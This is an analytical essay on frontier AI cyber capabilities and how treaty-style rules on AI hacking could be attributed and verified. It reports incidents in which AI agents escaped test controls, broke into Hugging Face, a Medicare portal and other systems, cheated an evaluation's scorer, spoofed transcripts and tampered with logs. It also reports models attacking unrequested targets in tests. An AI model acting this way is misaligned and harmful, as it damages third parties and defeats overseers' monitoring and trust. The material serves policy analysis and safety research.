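Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached the next threshold, Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its parameters against theft, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

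OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the slowdown in more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who received a top-priority alert from the monitoring system were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

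OpenAI also promised to revise the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do that before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical four days later. Its experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit-writing. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier High-rated model.

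OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions. On 5 November OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. By 1 December eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service could use GPT-6 Cyber too, and OpenAI had announced that a stronger successor would follow.

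### What the rating changed

Astra went on sale less than four weeks after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating. The rating delayed the model and narrowed access to some of its functions, but it did not stop OpenAI from finishing Astra or training its successors.

Even the delay was only partly due to the threshold. OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which agents running on other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The suspected Critical rating led OpenAI to also monitor all of Astra's tool use, control it more strictly and limit the model's release. So the intrusion seems to have stopped more training than Astra's suspected capability did.

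Under the ability clause, Astra would have been unlawful as soon as it had the skill, though the parties might disagree on when OpenAI should have known. If the developer had to prove inability, as the Beijing scientists proposed, OpenAI could not have done so from 7 August, when it could no longer rule the ability out. If the accuser had to prove ability, OpenAI might have been able to continue until September. Either way, it would then have had to give up a finished model, including all its other uses.

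If a Critical result had meant deleting Astra, OpenAI's evaluators would have been under great pressure to find that the model fell just short, and the words "many" and "hardened" in the definition of Critical would have given them room to do so. Instead, they could report the result knowing that OpenAI would still be able to sell the model. A threshold is therefore easier for a company to apply honestly when crossing it triggers safeguards rather than deletion. The weakness is that the same company decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it loses money until it decides they are.

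A ban without a purpose exception would also have hindered defenders considerably. OpenAI reported that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. The same model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

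Faced with the same problem in April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to selected defenders, whereas OpenAI sold Astra widely and put the hacking skill behind filters. Anthropic's method doesn't rely on a filter holding up against millions of users, some of whom will spend weeks trying to defeat it. But ordinary customers lose the model's other abilities, and Anthropic still has to trust everyone it gives access to. Neither company removed the hacking skill, so both would have broken the ability clause but not the use clause.

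One company's restraint also has limited effect while its rivals continue. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulation of a multi-step attack.

### Measuring what the models can do

The Last Ones, the simulation that Mythos Preview completed, has 32 steps. Its designers built in a route from the first machine to the goal, which a model must find and follow to succeed. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to be sure how much of the difference was luck. AISI acknowledges that its simulations up to that summer had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

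Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware, with tasks at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top tier, Elite. That result could be used to dispute the Critical rating, although OpenAI's definition does not require a model to succeed against every target.

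AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models started on the network without login details and had one instruction, to obtain an administrator's credential from the research section, which they pursued without human guidance.

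Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated fault cut the other short. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

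This is the best public evidence that a model meets the second Critical condition, because the models had only a general goal and devised methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many qualifications:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic defences, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
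- One of the protections built into Windows was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start.

The error matters most for autonomy, since the test measured what the models could do once they had a foothold, not whether they could get one. On the other hand, AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered the simulated network better protected than many real ones, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

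AISI raised its forecasts several times during 2026, but the models still progressed faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Anyone writing a fixed threshold into a treaty would face the same difficulty, because a skill level that seems far off when talks begin may be common by the time they end.

### Ability and inclination

In all of these tests, somebody told the model to attack. Another kind of test measures inclination, meaning whether a model attacks when nobody has asked it to. In September, AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's misuse-screening classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

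The 29.2 percent figure measures how often the model completed attacks it was not asked to carry out, so it is not comparable to the 11 out of 11 in Zero Energy, where the attack was the task. A highly skilled model that kept to its assignment could score zero on the September test, well below a less skilled model that often strayed from its assignment. Skill still affects the score, because a model must be able to complete an attack before it can complete an unrequested one, so some of Sol's lower figure may reflect weaker skills.

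In OpenAI's own test of inclination, the ranking of the two models was reversed. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as a tempting shortcut. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the shortcut in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, pointed to independent tests in which Astra exceeded its scope.

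Both results can be right, because a model's behaviour depends on the situation, and a developer can train a model to behave well in situations like those the developer already knows about. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face intrusion, and after that intrusion it trained Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably. AISI may have presented Astra with a temptation that the training didn't cover.

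A model's inclination makes no difference under the ability clause, but it is the best predictor of whether the owner will breach a rule on what AI systems do, such as a ban on unauthorised access by an agent. These two tests of the same model gave 0 and 29.2 percent, so a regulator who saw only one of them would have a poor idea of the risk.

### The skill behind the filter

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to catch what gets past the refusals, and looks for suspicious accounts afterwards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to stop. Sol refused 59 percent.

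The company's Daybreak programme for defenders shows how little separates a restricted model from an unrestricted one. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), customers in its first tier, Daybreak Blue, use Sol without the system-level cyber filters that apply to everyone else. The second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained further for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that this training makes the models more skilled and less likely to refuse.

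So the strongest skills are latent for most users but available to approved users and OpenAI itself. A government that relied on those filters to keep Astra harmless would be trusting OpenAI's choices and those of any state able to give it orders. It would also be trusting OpenAI's security, since a thief who copied the model's parameters could run the model without the filters.

OpenAI warned that the filters might also interrupt lawful work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task may stop altogether if it runs through the API. Before Daybreak expanded in August, many defenders had complained that leading models refused too much of their work. A company that loosens its filters to satisfy them will also let more attackers through.

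### How long would a limit on the leaders hold?

Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train out its refusals and run it without monitoring. A threshold that triggers filters therefore doesn't work for open-weight models, and a rule for them would have to restrict publication or development.

In July 2026 AISI found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. Astra was released in early September, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, comparable open-weight models would arrive between early January and early April 2027. With the older lag, they would arrive between March and July. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in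 open-weight models in 2027.

These dates are rough. AISI cautioned that its July result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra has since made another. The lag might also lengthen if the leaders stopped, because followers learn partly from them. OpenAI, for example, has reported attempts to "distill" its models, which means training a cheaper model on their answers.

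If the United States alone had forbidden its companies to develop anything at the Critical level, American models would have stopped just below Astra. On these figures, Chinese developers might have reached the same point within a year. After that, American companies would have been going without a skill that others had, and the pressure to drop the rule would have resembled the pressure that led five countries to leave the landmine treaty. A limit that includes China could last longer, but diplomats would have to work unusually fast. The group of experts in Geneva has two years just to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons.

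Even a few months can help defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", in which the strongest models are mostly in careful hands and people can use them to repair software before attackers catch up. That fairly describes what happened with Firefox, but it assumes that organisations install the repairs, which many are slow to do. The NCSC now wants them to fix flaws within hours.

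The window matters for OpenAI's limit too. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. The clause is a little like the French reservation to the Geneva Protocol, which released France from its promise once an enemy used gas. If an open-weight model with Astra's skills appears in 2027, OpenAI would have grounds to start relaxing the restrictions it adopted in September 2026.

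## Attacks by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September 2026. By then, AI agents had broken into companies and government websites, sometimes for human spies and sometimes when no one had asked them to. These intrusions give a first idea of who would have broken a rule like the use clause and how long it would have taken anyone else to find out.

### Espionage with Claude

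In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some of its customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group that the company called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

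Human operators chose the targets and set Claude to work on them. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while the operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion to make the main decisions. They had also misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

It is doubtful whether this breaks the use clause, which forbids attacks "without human direction". The clause concerns who controlled the attack, and Anthropic's percentage measures only how much of the work Claude did. An officer who approves five moves in a battle and never fires a shot has still directed it. Claude chose most of the steps between approvals, so a prosecutor could call those stretches autonomous, while the group's lawyer could call the whole operation AI-assisted. Writing a percentage into the rule wouldn't settle the matter, because the result depends on what is counted.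 Claude issued nearly all the commands but made almost none of the decisions about whom to attack.

The estimate is also open to doubt. Anthropic derived it from its own records and published no method that others could repeat. Security researchers complained that the company had released no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would have helped them look for the same intruders or check the link to China. Some critics saw the announcement as advertising, since it described the abilities of a model that Anthropic sells. But the company admitted that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and sometimes presented public information as secret. An advertiser would have had little reason to mention these errors, which suggest that the human operators had to check Claude's results.

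Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said China opposes hacking. Washington would not have had clear grounds for complaint under the 2015 pledge either, since a commercial purpose would again have been hard to prove.

If Claude's performance counted as being "able", the United States, not China, would have breached the ability clause, because it let Anthropic, an American company, have the forbidden system, while the group in China only had accounts to use it.

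Anthropic took about ten days to map the activity after detecting it. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* describes. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

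AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with a set of exercises called ExploitGym when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

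Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own report, describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages there. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

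Nobody had ordered the models to do this. OpenAI said they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they were looking for the test answers and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The outside investigators later gave a somewhat different motive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agents found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. At least one agent refused to join in, and a comment on that post on the online forum LessWrong quotes it describing another agent's conduct as "malicious". So some copies recognised that something was wrong. The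 public account of the others' aims changed within a month, even with the developer's help, so a rule that depended on the agents' aims would have been very hard to apply in July.

A rule based on OpenAI's intent would have been easier to apply. OpenAI probably would not have broken it, because its staff used the agents to attack practice targets, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on the way. Possibly nobody broke the use clause as drafted, even though about 700 agents broke into the company.

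### Who should answer for an unordered attack

Drafters could make each party strictly liable for what its AI systems do, even if no one was at fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must likewise pay for any damage the object does on the ground. Canada relied on the convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over its territory in 1978, and received about half of what it had claimed.

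Under a rule like this, the United States would have been responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as the agents got in, and nobody would have needed to work out a motive. The drawback is that the rule discourages developers from searching their old records for intrusions, because they might find several that no victim has noticed, and each would be a violation. Drafters could reduce the penalty for companies that report quickly, but the reduction would have to be large to outweigh the advantage of not looking.

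The second option is a duty to prevent. A party would break the rule only if it failed to take reasonable steps to stop its systems from attacking. Australia has treated foreign bribery this way since 2024. A company commits an offence if somebody working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

OpenAI would have struggled to use that defence in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident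 as unsafe, so a prosecutor would ask why the tests had run without them. OpenAI could reply that evaluators have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, which is a good reason to train away a model's refusals for a test but a poor one for leaving out the monitoring around it.

Almost all of this evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. If it had faced criminal charges for failing to prevent the intrusion, its lawyers might well have advised it not to publish a 37-page report on what it had missed.

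A duty to prevent attacks also needs a standard of knowledge. Under one of the UN's eleven voluntary norms, states should not "knowingly" allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. That word would probably have excused the United States, since even OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. A stricter rule could also cover what the developer should have known, and the missed warnings would then be strong evidence against the developer.

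The third option is a rule on the AI's own acts, like the World Economic Forum group's example of "unauthorized system access". An investigator would only have to establish that an agent entered a system without permission, which was clear from the start in the Hugging Face case. But drafters would still have to decide whether the developer is responsible for every such act or only for those it could reasonably have prevented.

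They would also have to decide what counts as one system. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part in the attack. If the rule applied to each running copy, those agents complied with it. If it applied to the model, an attack by some copies would put all of them in violation, and the developer might have to withdraw a product that millions of people had used harmlessly.

### The Medicare portal

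Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance, learned of its own breach only when OpenAI told it.

Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and took both public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November after a senator asked for them.

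OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. Staff found the email nearly 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

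OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it, 83 in all, and the government then took nine more to tell its own leaders. The usual figure of 84 days mixes American and Australian dates. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29 days. Finding the intrusion sooner would have taken better monitoring, which a duty to prevent intrusions could require.

The use clause would not have covered this case either, since nobody had directed the agent to the portal. In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI would face legal consequences, according to the headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*. By November he was calling the hack minor, and OpenAI seemed unlikely to face any penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that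 the agent had broken no current law. That conclusion is largely untested because the federal police never opened an investigation. They told a parliamentary inquiry that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it did not publish the review's findings. The recommendations ask officials to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so a company might have to report an agent's conduct even if it had done no damage. Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, it would apply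 when a model did harm that its company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke argued that no one should be able to plead that they did not know "the computer was loaded".

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It has not decided how long companies will have to report, but expects to give some protection to those that report on time. According to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, the government also hasn't defined how much a company must have known, or how careless it must have been, to commit the new offence.

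For now, companies decide whether to disclose such intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Their support makes sense because a duty on every company would stop honest ones from looking worse than silent ones.

### Who noticed first

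OpenAI appears to have become faster at reporting intrusions. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry in October that the company now monitors models live during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they interact with the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he credited this monitoring for a later case in which OpenAI told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours that an agent had entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

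OpenAI's monitoring missed an agent's activity on a German wiki. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* describes how two outside researchers found two months of that activity by searching the open web.

| Intrusion | Who first noticed it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic, in its own records | Public told about two months after detection |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Public told three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later |
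| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Agency told after 83 days |
| New South Wales database | OpenAI, through live monitoring | State government told within 48 hours |
| German wiki | Two outside researchers | After two months of activity |

Of the victims in the table, only Hugging Face, a technology company, seems to have discovered its intruder without help. The others might never have found out on their own. The table includes only intrusions that somebody detected and disclosed, so the typical delay in detection is probably longer than these cases suggest.

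Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, which dated back to April. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the search had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

### Attribution with the developer's help

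Investigators can take months to attribute an attack when they have only the victim's network to work from, but attributing the Hugging Face attack took a week because OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, was also investigating. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were responsible for the attack it had read about.

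The developer's records can also help show whether anyone ordered the attack, which a victim's records can hardly do. A developer can look up what its staff told the agents to do and what the agents wrote to one another. FireEye had no such records when it tried to judge how far the Chinese government directed the 72 groups it studied. If states agreed to a rule on ordered attacks, a government accused of breaking it could claim that its agent had acted alone, and only the full records could show whether that was true.

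These records are good evidence, but some may be false. According to noze, METR found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs. An investigator therefore needs copies that the agents could not have altered.

OpenAI also controlled what the outsiders examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July. That left out the weeks that matter most under a duty to prevent, in May and June, when the behaviour first appeared and OpenAI missed the warnings. A comment on LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash.

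METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. A company could reasonably worry about its trade secrets, and a government would worry more if its armed forces also used the model.

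The developer can help less when the attackers are its customers. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do and how often people intervened, which is better evidence about human direction than any victim could have collected. But it could not tell from its records alone who was giving the operators their orders. Anthropic has not published the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state, so other governments have to trust the company or rely on their own intelligence.

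### Attribution without it

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have had records of its activity or accounts to ban. The victims would have had only the traces on their own networks as evidence.

Working hours and language settings helped FireEye place the groups it tracked in China, but they would be poor clues to the owner of an AI agent, which can work all night and write in any language. Investigators could still learn something from the servers the attack came through and from what the agent stole. They would find it very hard to show whether a person had approved each step, approved none of them, or never ordered the attack at all.

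If one government accused another of an AI cyberattack, the accused state might hold the only records. It could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September to claim that an agent had acted without orders. The other government could not check this without the agent's instructions and transcripts, which might reveal what else the accused state's systems can do.

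## How each kind of ban on AI could be checked

Inspectors would check compliance with a ban on the ability mostly before any attack, and with a ban on the act mostly after one. Researchers have worked out much more about the first kind of check than the second.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the first job into three parts. Inspectors have to confirm that AI chips are doing the work their owner declared, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which includes training a frontier model but not running an attack. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardest practice network, a typical run cost $168.

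### Training runs and hidden chips

Inspectors would first need a list of models to examine. Governments could make one by requiring developers to register every training run above a set size, measured in computing operations. Proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷.

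A register lists only what developers declare. Somebody who wanted to break the rule would train on chips that inspectors didn't know about, and how many they would need depends on the limit. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them would need at least about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, but more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷.

A hidden site with a thousand chips would be hard to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. A thousand can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or a hospital, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. In one small trial, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

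Chips are easier to track from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. But millions are already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

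An inspector can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tried a basic version of this check on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

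The method doesn't work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. An owner could also delay the replies to obscure where a chip is, or use fast private lines to make it appear elsewhere. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese firms rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries.

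The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the Chip Security Act had cleared its last hurdle for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The version that a House committee approved in March lets officials choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive.

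Even on-site inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

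Location checks expose fairly little, but a visit exposes details an army would be reluctant to show a rival, such as a data centre's layout and how many chips its owner has.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can ask its owner to show how its chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove that lawful work used 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 could have performed about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is less than the 10²⁴ the draft treaty allows for training a new model, but about seven times its limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing one. The owner could therefore account for 97 percent of the chips' time and still hide the stage of training in which a developer might teach a model to attack.

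The owner also has to prove the 7 million hours. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Nobody has built such computers for rival states. The rerun would also use the model, code and data that the developer most wants to keep secret.

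Other methods record what chips do as they run. H100s already track their operations, memory accesses and power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no working prototype turns such counters into a trustworthy meter. Inspectors could also tap the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this, but so far only as a schematic design.

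A more ambitious idea is to put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The second processor could record what the chip does or refuse to let it do forbidden work. Rival states would each worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each side could supply its own processor and that the device could lock if the two disagreed.

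They also propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices past the other checks, this one would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The check would suit a rule on training, since a cheat would need many altered devices to train a large model. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need only one altered device to copy a finished model out of the system, and the check would have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching it.

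Inspectors could start using human sources now, such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues count these as three of their six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. The human layers depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and only a few people might know that an ordinary coding model was good at breaking into power companies.

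If checks do not give enough assurance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but few governments would accept it for their most valuable data centres.

These methods could at best show that nobody had secretly trained a large model, but not whether a lawful model can carry out cyberattacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. Inspectors would have to test the models to enforce the ability clause.

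### Testing a rival's model

The developer would have to let inspectors run its model with the safeguards off. It wouldn't want the inspectors to copy the model, and they would want to keep their test tasks secret because the developer could train the model to pass or fail them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough against a well-funded state. Inspectors would also check that the model they tested was the one in use.

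The test results would be sensitive too. If a model broke into a test system through an unknown flaw in real software, the inspectors would learn a working attack. A rival government's inspectors might pass it to their own hackers.

Friendly governments have begun to compare testing methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same two sets of hacking tasks on two open-source models, partly to find out which settings changed the scores. They examined, for example, how often a model failed only because it had reached its token limit. This is useful groundwork, but the participants did not have to deal with secrecy, because anybody can download an open-source model.

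### What a failed test proves

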